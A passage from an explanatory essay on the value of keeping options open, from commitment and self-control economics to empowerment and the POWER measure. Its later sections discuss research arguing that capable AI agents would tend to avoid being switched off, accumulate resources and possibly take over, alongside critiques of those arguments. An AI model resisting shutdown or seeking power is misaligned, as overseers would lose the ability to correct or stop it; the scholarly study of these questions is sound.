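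Suppose next that the 22 is only an average, and that demand is equally likely to turn out higher or lower by the same amount. A firm that waits learns the demand, and whether its rival has committed, before it chooses its output. The table shows average profits.

| Size of the rise or fall in demand | Both wait | One commits, the other waits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 each | 18 and 9 | 16 each |
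| 3 | 17 each | 18 and 11.25 | 16 each |
| 6 | 20 each | 18 and 18 | 16 each |

A firm that commits alone earns 18 on average however much demand varies, because it always makes 6 units. A pair of firms that both wait earn more as demand varies more, because they can adjust their output to it. If M is the average price of the first unit minus its cost (12 here) and σ is the size of the rise or fall, committing against a rival that waits is better when

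M²/8 > (M² + σ²)/9

that is, when σ is below M/√8, or about 4.2.

When demand varies by 3, each firm does better by committing, whatever its rival does. It earns 18 instead of 17 if the rival waits, and 16 instead of 11.25 if the rival commits. So both commit and each earns 16, less than the 17 each would earn if neither had the option to commit. When demand varies by 6, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, and each earns 20.

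Economists who have studied rival firms with unequal costs find that the low-cost firm typically values commitment, relative to flexibility, more than the high-cost firm does. The low-cost firm has a wider margin, so it gains more from making its rival produce less.

Whether commitment helps also depends on how firms compete. In the example, it helps because the rival produces less when the committed firm produces more. If the firms competed by setting prices, a firm that committed to a low price would usually lead its rival to cut its own price, and both would earn less. A firm in that market may prefer to stay flexible even if it knows exactly what demand will be.

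### When the agent may be tempted

An agent can also want fewer options because it doesn't trust itself to choose well later. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later, as in Kreps's model, but who expects some of the items to tempt her. She values a menu A at

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where the first maximum is over the items x on the menu and the second is over the items y on the same menu. Here u(x) is what item x is worth to her if it is the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. When the time comes, she picks the item with the highest u + v. If this isn't the most tempting item, she pays a cost of self-control, which is the difference in v between the most tempting item and the one she picks.

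Suppose a dieter can have salad, with u = 10 and v = 0, or cake, with u = 4 and v = 4.

| Menu | Calculation | Value | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 − 0 | 10 | Salad |
| Cake only | 8 − 4 | 4 | Cake |
| Salad and cake | 10 − 4 | 6 | Salad |

With both on the menu, she eats the salad, but resisting the cake lowers her score by 4 points. She would therefore give up as many as 4 points for a menu without cake, even though she never eats it. If the cake were more tempting, with v = 8, she would eat it, because its u + v would be 12, against 10 for the salad. The menu with both would then be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as cake alone.

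Other economists explain such behaviour by assuming that a person's preferences change over time, so that she plans to eat salad but will want cake when the time comes. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, contrast this approach with their own, which allows for self-control. In the first approach, an option harms her only if she will take it. A dieter who is sure to choose the salad loses nothing by having cake on the menu, because she has nothing to resist. So one way to tell the theories apart is to see whether people will pay to avoid temptations they expect to resist.

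An agent may have reason to distrust its later choices, and so gain from having fewer options, even when nothing tempts it in the ordinary sense. In Gagne and Dayan's example, an agent that looks only at its worst cases plans to take a gamble and then switches to a guaranteed 0. If it could remove the guaranteed 0 in advance, the average of its worst 10% of cases would rise from 0 to 0.7.

An agent may have reasons both to keep an option and to remove it. Suppose that on some days the dieter will have a good reason to eat cake, such as a birthday, and its u will then be 16. On those days, having cake on the menu raises her utility from 10 to 16. On other days it lowers it from 10 to 6. If p is the chance of a birthday, she should keep cake on the menu when

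6p > 4(1 − p)

that is, when p is above 40%. If she could decide on the day, before she saw the cake, she would do better still by removing it only when there was no birthday.

Gul and Pesendorfer's theory includes an axiom called *set betweenness*, under which combining two menus gives a menu no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose crisps are worth the same to the dieter as cake, and she will crave one or the other with equal probability. The snack she craves has v = 4, and the other has v = 0. A menu of salad and cake is worth 8, as is a menu of salad and crisps, because she has to resist only half the time. But a menu with all three is worth 6, because it always includes the snack she craves. The combined menu is worse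 than either of the smaller ones, which violates the axiom.

Noor and Takeoka's *Uphill Self-Control* (2009) changes the theory in a different way, by letting each further bit of resistance take more effort than the last. A temptation that a person resists can then change what she picks. Suppose the effort of resisting subtracts from u a quarter of the square of the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she picks. If she can have salad (u = 10, v = 0) or a sandwich (u = 7, v = 2), salad leaves her with 10 − 1 = 9 and the sandwich with 7, so she picks salad. If the menu also includes a rich cake (u = 0, v = 6), salad leaves her with 10 − 9 = 1 and the sandwich with 7 − 4 = 3, so she picks the sandwich as a compromise. In Gul and Pesendorfer's version, she would pick salad from both menus because it has the highest u + v in each.

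### When options need attention or upkeep

The rule that more options can't hurt also assumes that an agent can ignore an option without effort, but often it has to examine an option to find out whether it is worth having. Suppose the values of an agent's options have a standard deviation of 10, and examining each option uses up 2 points. By Smith and Winkler's figures, examining a third option raises the value of the best one found by 2.9 points on average, and a fourth raises it by only 1.8, so the agent should stop after three. Extra options do no harm if the agent can stop there, but each one makes it worse off if it has to read the whole list to find the three it wants.

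Other options disappear unless the agent keeps working to preserve them. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested how people deal with such options in a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid a small random sum. A click on another door took the player to that room but paid nothing. In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. The players did not know that every room paid an average of 3 cents per click. The doors stayed available for some players, while for the others each click shrank the doors of the other two rooms by a fifteenth of their full width. A single click on a shrinking door restored it to full size, but a door neglected for 15 clicks vanished for good.

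Under these rules, a player who wants to stay in one room and keep one spare door open has to use two of every 15 clicks to visit the other room and come back, which costs her about 13% of her income. Keeping both spare doors open takes three of every 15 clicks, or 20%. If all the rooms pay the same on average and she knows this, keeping the spare doors open earns her nothing extra.

Players with shrinking doors switched rooms 16.70 times on average, compared with 7.47 times for players with permanent doors. They gave up 14% of the profit they could have made by staying in one room, while players with permanent doors gave up 8%. Shin and Ariely point out that this alone doesn't show that anyone was irrational, because players had to visit the rooms to learn what they paid. *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), also treats the game as a version of the "explore/exploit" dilemma,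 in which an agent divides its time between an option it knows to be good and others that might be better. Learning is less of a reason to switch near the end of the game, when little time is left to use what one learns. In the last ten clicks, players with shrinking doors still switched 1.27 times on average, compared with 0.75 times for players with permanent doors.

The second experiment had 105 players. Some got a practice round, and others were told beforehand that all three rooms had the same average. The extra information reduced switching somewhat, but players with shrinking doors still switched more than players with permanent doors, by a similar margin. They also kept visiting their least favoured room until about click 27 of 50, while players with permanent doors stopped visiting theirs after about 10 clicks. The experiment had many groups with few people in each, so it could have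 missed a moderate effect of information.

In the third experiment, Shin and Ariely charged some of the 86 players 3 cents for every switch, on top of the lost click. Players with shrinking doors switched 13.26 times on average and the others 5.36 times, and the fee didn't clearly change the difference. Shin and Ariely say the fee doubled the cost of switching, but they also list the average payoff per click as 10 cents, which would make the increase only 30%.

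The last experiment gives the clearest evidence of a mistake. Some players could bring back a vanished door at any time for free, so they had no reason to visit a room just to keep it available. They still switched 10.38 times on average, compared with 6.06 times for players who had the same choices but permanent doors. This comparison included only 42 people. Charging 6 or 30 cents to bring back a door made no clear difference. Shin and Ariely conclude that the players were mainly trying to avoid the unpleasantness of seeing a door disappear, rather than trying to preserve flexibility.

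The experiments show that people can give up too much to keep options open, but not that a rational agent would do better without those options. Once a player knew that the rooms paid the same, she could have let two of the shrinking doors vanish and lost nothing. But a player who knows that she will try to keep the doors open anyway has a good reason to want them closed in advance, just as the dieter has a good reason to avoid cake.

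### Are people happier with choices they can't change?

Psychologists have also found that being able to reverse a choice can make people like what they chose less. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, ran a photography course in which each student made two prints and gave one up. Some students could swap the prints over the next few days, and the others could not. A few days later, the students who could not swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other one, than those who could. Another group of students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected no difference.

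The main comparison involved 25 students. They knew before choosing a print whether they could swap it later, so those who couldn't may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert also left out the one student who did swap. This makes sense for measuring how people feel about a choice they keep, but she made the most direct use of being able to change her mind.

In a second study, people ranked nine art posters and chose either their third or fourth favourite to take home. They learned whether they could exchange it only after choosing, so this couldn't affect how carefully they chose. Fifteen minutes later, those who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it 0.71 places higher on average than before, and those who could ranked it about the same. Of the 29 people compared, 12 had picked the poster they originally ranked lower, so the rankings may not have reflected what they wanted. When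 Gilbert and Ebert described the study to 89 other people, 66.3% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange.

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people start looking for the good points of an outcome once they know they are stuck with it. In a later paper, *Keeping one's options open*, people who had made a reversible choice had less working memory available and felt more regret than people whose choice was final, and the loss of working memory statistically accounted for some of the regret. Three more studies in *Reversible decisions* (2013) suggest that people who can still change their minds dwell on the faults of what they chose and the attractions of what they rejected.

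*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a review of this research, overstates the evidence when it calls the loss of satisfaction from reversible choices unequivocal. There appears to be no preregistered direct replication of Gilbert and Ebert's studies, and later work suggests that the effect depends on the choice and the person. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found that being able to reverse a choice lowered satisfaction when people chose on quality, but less so when they chose on taste. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes a study by Shiner, who expected people who search hard for the best option to be more comfortable with reversible choices than people who settle for a good enough one.

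If being able to reverse a choice makes people enjoy it less, a rational person should subtract that loss from the value of the option to reverse it. Suppose a shop's return policy reduces enjoyment by 1 point for every customer who keeps a purchase, and one customer in ten uses the policy. The nine who keep their purchases lose 9 points in total, so the policy benefits customers on average only if a return is worth more than 9 points to the tenth. A customer who knows little about the product may gain more than that, and Gilbert and Ebert agree that the chance to change one's mind can be valuable when a serious mistake is likely. They found that people fail to account for the loss of enjoyment. A firm that buys machines it can return has no such loss to count, because its profit from a machine doesn't depend on how much anyone likes it.

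## Can versatility be scored without knowing the goal?

A firm can calculate the value of the right to return a machine because it knows what it wants the machine for. Other agents have to choose a position before they know what they will want, or don't have time to work out the value of every later action. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that rate a position by what an agent could do from it, whatever the agent's goal. All of these scores still depend on some assumption about which goals matter.

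### Counting moves and end positions

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed a simple formula that a computer could use to rate a chess position without playing the game to the end. It gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It also counts *mobility*, adding a tenth of a point for every legal move the player has beyond her opponent's, so ten extra moves are worth as much as a pawn.

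The psychiatrist Eliot Slater examined master chess games in the same year and found that the eventual winners tended to have more moves available. That doesn't show that mobility caused the wins, since a player who has captured more pieces usually has more moves too. Mobility also includes bad moves, which make up most of the legal moves in a chess position.

In the 1970s, the operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead counted end positions instead of moves, and only the acceptable ones. His *robustness score* for a first decision is

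robustness = acceptable end positions still within reach / all acceptable end positions

If all three sites are acceptable ends for the expedition, the junction camp scores 1 and the specialised camp scores 1/3. If only site 1 is acceptable, both camps score 1, although the expedition is more likely to succeed from the specialised camp. The planner has to know which ends are acceptable, but the score doesn't account for how likely each one is to be needed, how much it is worth or how reliably the agent can reach it.

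### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, and without imagining how their lives would go with and without one. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is an attempt to measure this kind of preparedness. It is the amount of information that an agent's actions can send to its own later observations:

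empowerment of s = the largest I(A; S′ | s) over all ways of choosing A at random

A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards. I is their *mutual information*, which is how many bits an observer who saw S′ would learn about A. One bit is enough to tell two equally likely actions apart. The formula takes the largest value of I because it measures what the agent could do from s rather than what it usually does.

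If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a large open grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. It can choose from 25 sequences of two steps, but many end in the same cell as another sequence.

| Starting cell | Cells within one step | Cells within two steps |
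|---|---|---|
| Middle of the grid | 5 (2.3 bits) | 13 (3.7 bits) |
| Middle of an edge | 4 (2.0 bits) | 9 (3.2 bits) |
| Corner | 3 (1.6 bits) | 6 (2.6 bits) |

Empowerment differs from a count of possible results when those results are uncertain. If the wind carries the agent to one of 13 cells at random, whatever it does, 13 cells are possible but its empowerment is zero, because nobody could tell its action from where it lands. Partial control gives a value in between. An agent that can go left or right has 1 bit of empowerment if it always goes the way it chooses, about 0.53 bits if it goes the wrong way 10% of the time, and none if it goes the wrong way half the time.

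Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of each cell in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, looking five steps ahead. It ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 cells within reach. Cells with higher empowerment also tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, so an agent that looked only five steps ahead could roughly estimate how central its position was. This doesn't hold everywhere, because something just beyond the agent's horizon could completely change how central that position is.

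### What empowerment leaves to the designer

Empowerment counts only changes the agent can perceive. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, the cells near the box score higher, because two paths to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, every cell scores the same. If the box is fixed, the cells around it score lower because the box blocks the way, whether or not the agent can see it.

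A designer who gives the agent a sensor for the box has decided that its position matters. The score doesn't include a goal, but the choice of sensors determines which differences count as options, much as the choice of attributes determines which differences count in a measure of diversity.

The designer also has to choose how many steps ahead the agent looks. With one step, it notices only the walls right next to it. With 100 steps in a maze of 100 cells, it can reach every cell from every other, so every cell scores 6.6 bits and the score can't help it choose between them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", who were too powerful to find one position better than another. Longer horizons also take much more computation. An agent with five available moves has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten.

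An agent needs to know its situation to have control over it. Suppose a boat's steering is reversed on half of all days. A pilot who knows whether it is reversed today can choose to go left or right, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If she doesn't know, she has none, because the boat is equally likely to go left or right whichever way she turns the wheel.

Most calculations of empowerment assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Salge and colleagues expect that letting it react to what it sees would usually make little difference, which is reasonable for a maze where only the agent's own moves change anything. But the junction camp was worth choosing only because the expedition could hear where it was needed before setting out, and a score calculated for a route fixed in advance leaves this out.

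Even a perfectly calculated score can lead the agent away from what its owner wants. Salge and colleagues report that agents maximising empowerment have balanced poles and found the middle of mazes without being given a task. They also warn that such an agent won't seek a goal in a position with low empowerment, such as a treasure at the end of a blind alley.

### Keeping future paths open

In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a score based on physics. They considered all the paths a system could follow over a set period and calculated their entropy, which is higher when there are more paths and they are more evenly likely. The system then feels a *causal entropic force*:

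force = T × the rate at which path entropy rises as the system moves

where T sets the strength of the force. It pushes the system towards positions with more possible futures. In a simulation, it was enough to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, because a pole that has fallen over has fewer paths open to it.

Wissner-Gross and Freer presented this as a possible link between intelligence and thermodynamics. Salge and colleagues point out that the link depends on a principle of maximum entropy production, which physicists had tried and failed to derive from more basic laws. They also consider the force less specific than empowerment. Path entropy doesn't distinguish the futures an agent can choose from those that might happen to it, so the wind that left the agent on the grid with no empowerment could give it many possible paths.

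A system that only tries to keep its options open also has no reason to choose any of them. Similarly, a large enough bonus for open options would keep the cleaning robot in the middle of its hallway.

### Do people seek empowerment?

Klyubin and colleagues suggested that evolution may have produced animals that act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. In 2023, Brändle and colleagues tested a version of this idea on people, using data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Players tended to favour combinations that would give them an object with many further uses, and trying to make successful combinations didn't fully explain this preference. The preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, where players couldn't use their knowledge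 of the world to guess an object's uses.

The result fits the idea that people value options before they know how they will use them. But the aim of this game is to discover objects, so an object that leads to many others is useful for the goal the players already have. A stronger test would use a task in which having more options didn't also mean scoring better.

### Averaging over many goals

A more direct method is to list the possible goals, calculate how well an agent could achieve each one from a given position, and take the average. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure of this kind, which they write in capitals:

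POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

A *reward function* R assigns a number to every position and represents one possible goal. V_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can expect from s if R is its goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting at s, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average per step, and E is the average over possible goals, weighted by their probabilities.

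The analyst now has to make the assumption about goals explicit by giving each goal a probability. POWER is closely related to Kreps's formula for the value of a menu, with random goals in place of the diner's future tastes.

Suppose an agent can go to any of n end positions and stay there, and their rewards are independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The best of them is below x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ. The average best reward is therefore

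∫ (1 − xⁿ) dx from 0 to 1 = n/(n + 1)

| End positions within reach | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average best reward | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Going from 1 end position to 10 adds as many bits of empowerment as going from 10 to 100. But the second increase raises the average best reward by only 0.08, because an agent with 10 end positions to choose from can usually find a good one already.

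The same calculation can take cost and the chance of success into account. Suppose a rescue at each of the expedition's three sites will be worth anything from 0 to 100 points, and the team will learn the values before it leaves. The specialised camp is then worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 points on average, and the junction camp is worth 0.8 × 75 − 5 = 55.

POWER also counts what the agent can do on the way. In an example based on one that Turner and colleagues use against empowerment, a traveller will have lunch in one of two towns and spend the night in one of two others. In the first region, each lunch town has a road to a different night town, while in the second, each has roads to both. She can reach two towns at each stage in either region, so her empowerment is always 1 bit. If the towns have random rewards between 0 and 1, her best trip is worth 1.23 on average in the first region and 1.33 in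 the second, where she can choose the better lunch town and the better night town separately. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be adjusted to count whole paths.

The standard definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so it can greatly overstate what the agent can do. Someone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning number, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five end positions, two of which the agent can reach only by choosing one particular action among an astronomical number. With the uniform rewards used above, on average an agent that acts at random gets 0.5, one that knows the way to three ends gets 0.75, and one that knows the way to all five gets 0.83.

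### Why most goals favour the position with more options

An agent that knows its own goal doesn't need POWER, because it can calculate continuation values for that goal. POWER averages over possible goals, so it is useful to an agent that doesn't know its goal yet, or to an observer who doesn't know what goal an agent has. Turner and colleagues were mainly interested in what such an observer can predict.

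Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to end position a, and the right branch lets it choose between b and c. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, but the observer doesn't know which end has which reward. There are six ways to assign them:

| Rewards at a, b and c | Better branch | Rewards after swapping a and b | Better branch after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Left | 2, 3, 1 | Right |
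| 3, 1, 2 | Left | 1, 3, 2 | Right |
| 2, 1, 3 | Right | 1, 2, 3 | Right |

Whenever the left branch is better, swapping the rewards of a and b makes the right branch better. The right branch is therefore better in at least as many assignments as the left. It is also better in the two assignments where c is best, which brings its total to four, compared with two for the left.

The argument works for any set of rewards. If they are 10, 0 and 0, the right branch is better in two of the three possible assignments. If they are 10, 10 and 0, it is better in one and ties in the other two. The observer only needs to count the ways of rearranging the rewards, without assuming that they are uniform or independent.

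Turner and colleagues prove this for a large class of decision problems. If relabelling the positions turns everything the agent can do from position A into something it can do from position B, then B has at least as much POWER as A under most reward functions. An action that leads to the larger set of possibilities is also the best action under most reward functions, provided the agent can't reach either set by another route.

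"Most" here means that at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller, so a tie counts. If the larger set adds something that could be the best choice, then for some rewards a strict majority favours it.

The proviso about other routes is needed because seeking POWER can be a detour. In one of their counterexamples, an agent can go north to a position with a POWER of 0.75 or north-east to one with a POWER of 0.67. With uniform rewards, going north is the best choice only a third of the time. The agent can reach three ends from the northern position and only two from the north-eastern one, but the north-eastern route is the better way to those two, so the agent goes north only if the third end is the best of the three.

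### What the theorems imply about AI systems

Turner and colleagues wanted to test the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for in 2012. It holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. If it is true, people could have reason to fear a very capable AI system without knowing its goals, because it might take resources from them or resist being switched off.

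Models of AI systems often represent being switched off as a single position that the agent can't leave. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and it could instead stay in any of nine other positions. If the ten positions are assigned ten different rewards, being switched off is best in one in ten of the possible assignments. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it best to avoid being switched off. In their Pac-Man example, a player who dies reaches one "game over" position, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

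They infer that a highly capable agent of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. They also conjecture that agents that discount the future very little would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they say their theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Real systems rarely follow the best possible policy and can't observe everything, and the paper doesn't establish when seeking POWER would take power away from others.

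In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system a reason to take over the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. These were his own judgements, not results of the theorems.

The dissertation also extends the mathematics to decision-makers that don't find the best policy. They only have to be *retargetable*, which means roughly that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. Turner argues that useful methods of training AI are often retargetable. He also gives lower limits on the share of settings that lead to power-seeking, and these limits rise with the amount of power at stake. These results answer the objections that real systems aren't optimal and that "most" in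 the original theorem might mean barely half.

### What does "most" count?

The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the world into positions, because an outcome split in two gets twice as many chances to be the best.

Thorstad (2026) turns this into an objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose designers replace the switched-off position with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless positions where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is best more often than staying in the outside world. If there are three places to stay outside, a single switched-off position is best in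 a quarter of the ways to give each position a different reward. If 100 Dreamland positions replace the switched-off one, one of them is best in 100 out of 103.

Thorstad says that if the argument from counting is sound, designers could solve the problem by offering AI systems a Dreamland. The argument might fail because a sensible agent would see that all the positions in Dreamland are much the same, but then counting positions also can't show that the agent would avoid being switched off.

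The second answer is clearly better. A hundred ways of counting sheep are near-duplicates, and an agent that doesn't care about sheep will give them all about the same reward. But this doesn't fully establish the opposite conclusion. The positions an agent can reach while it is running may differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as how many paperclips exist or whether somebody has proved a theorem. That is a plausible reason to expect many agents to avoid being switched off, but it relies on an assumption about goals that doesn't follow from the symmetry argument.

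### Do real goals resemble random ones?

An observer who correctly counts the possible goals may still learn little about which goals people will actually give to AI systems. Thorstad, who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, compares himself with an agent who has those two values swapped and would rob her. The swap is possible, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to rearrange his values in favour of crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

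Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that their conclusion about an arbitrary reward function applies when there is no other information, and that designers normally try to specify a good one. But they reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking. So the disagreement is about how accurately designers can train a system toward the intended goal, which the theorem doesn't address.

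Training sometimes gives an agent goals that its designers didn't intend. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys too, and in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected those and ignored the chests. He argues that a system trained on a large part of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It said that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research.

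This shows that the model could recognise an unacceptable plan when someone described it. But it is weak evidence about what a system would do during a long task, because an answer to a hypothetical question has no consequences for the system's goal. An agent with harmful goals would also have reason to give the same answer, as Thorstad himself notes when discussing how hard such goals are to detect.

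### Does a preference for options protect survival?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an observer could predict if an AI system's desires really were random. He assigns a random value to every complete way the world might turn out. These values are independent of each other and have the same average. Each outcome includes what the agent did to bring it about, so the agent may care about its own actions as well as their results.

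In a one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it has no bias towards survival, resources or anything else. With three or more actions, it is slightly biased towards those that leave less to chance. An action that is certain to lead to one outcome has the full spread of possible values. A gamble between two equally likely outcomes averages their values, so it has only about 71% of that spread and is less likely to be the best or the worst choice. In Gallow's illustration, three actions that leave different amounts to chance are chosen with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

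Gallow doubts that this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own thinking, for example, may become less able to predict what it will do.

He does find a bias towards keeping options open when the agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. It should take today's prize only if it is the best of the ten, so if its desires for them are random, it waits nine times out of ten.

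The agent also tends to keep its desires. In Gallow's example, changing them would commit it to one outcome, while keeping them lets it choose between two others. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

Preferring more choices is different from preferring to stay alive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires will probably play.

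This result depends on what counts as a different outcome, as it did in Dreamland. Gallow's agent gives unrelated values to being alive without having played, being alive after one round and being alive after two. Suppose instead that the only outcomes it distinguishes are being dead and carrying out each of nine activities, and that playing doesn't change which activities it can carry out if it lives. It should then take the safe option unless being dead is the best of the ten outcomes, so with random values it is 90% likely to choose safety. Gallow is right that a bias towards options doesn't guarantee a bias towards survival, but the second description seems closer to most goals that people give to machines.

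Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

### How far can power predict a choice?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He treats a position as a set of *lotteries*, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from it. He then gives the agent random utilities, on three conditions. No outcome has a better chance of being valuable than any other, no set of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. How well an observer can predict its choice depends on how one position exceeds the other:

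| Lotteries available from the more powerful position | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All of the other position's, and more | More than half the time |
| More than the other position's in every direction | Practically certain |
| All of the other position's after relabelling the outcomes, and more | At least half the time |

The first line is the ordering by inclusion. The agent never does worse with the larger set, and under some utilities it does better. This doesn't contradict Gallow's finding of even odds. If each outcome includes the action that led to it, two actions have no outcomes in common, so neither action's set of outcomes can contain the other's.

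For the second line, suppose there are three outcomes. From one position, the agent can give any outcome a probability of 0.5, with 0.25 for each of the others. From another, it can give any outcome a probability of 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others. Whatever it wants, it does better from the second position, and it would accept some risk to get there. If its favourite outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, it should accept any chance p of complete failure below 37.5%, because (1 − p) × 0.8 is then still more than 0.5. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power might widen an agent's choices in this way, though he admits that this is a considerable idealisation.

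The third line is close to Turner and colleagues' symmetry argument, and Tarsney shows why it can't promise more than even odds:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers a relabelled copy of the upper lottery and one more lottery. But the third outcome has the same probability in every lottery, so the decision depends only on the first two. An agent that prefers outcome 1 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so going up and going down remain equally likely.

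Tarsney uses the first two results to support some of Bostrom's examples. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, and a living one could in principle get much the same result by doing nothing, so survival keeps that option open. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. Gallow finds such results uninteresting if they depend on defining power as useful and without drawbacks. By that standard, he says, birthday candles are valuable to everyone. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent will give up something or take risks to gain power, though not how much it will give up or risk.

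The larger limitation is that real choices seldom fit the first two lines, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that predicts choices in this way can rank every pair of positions, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals often can't predict what it will do. He expects better predictions when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because from such a position the agent could bring about nearly everything it could from any other.

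### How much power would an agent seek?

A theorem about which of two positions an agent prefers doesn't show what it would sacrifice to reach the better one. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that showing power-seeking AI threatens humanity requires showing that many agents would want power badly enough to accept the permanent and catastrophic disempowerment of everyone else.

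He finds that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show that a system would try to disempower humanity. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to help people or to save the whales. A tendency to avoid being switched off mainly explains why a system already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, not why it would try in the first place.

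This is a fair account of what the theorems leave out, and Turner and colleagues make much the same point about other agents' loss of power. But the account doesn't show that the danger is small. An agent that put no value on human welfare would lose nothing it cared about by taking control, so even a modest gain in power could be enough to make it try. Whether AI systems will be like that depends on what they learn to value.

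Tarsney says he isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because it is unclear whether training can reliably remove a tendency to seek power. Gallow likewise concludes that researchers need to study what future AI systems are likely to desire, and whether they will have desires at all.

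## How can the four considerations be combined in one decision rule?

An agent that knows its goal still has to weigh its later options against the chance of success, the cost and the danger, though it doesn't have to rely on a goal-free score such as empowerment. Suppose a drone operator can choose among four routes to a goal worth 100 points, and wrecking the drone would lose 400 points.

| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Chance of a wreck | Worth of later options | Total |
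|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95% | 20 | 3% | 5 | 68 |
| Middle | 85% | 15 | 1% | 15 | 81 |
| Slow | 70% | 5 | 0.1% | 25 | 89.6 |
| Roundabout | 65% | 12 | 1% | 10 | 59 |

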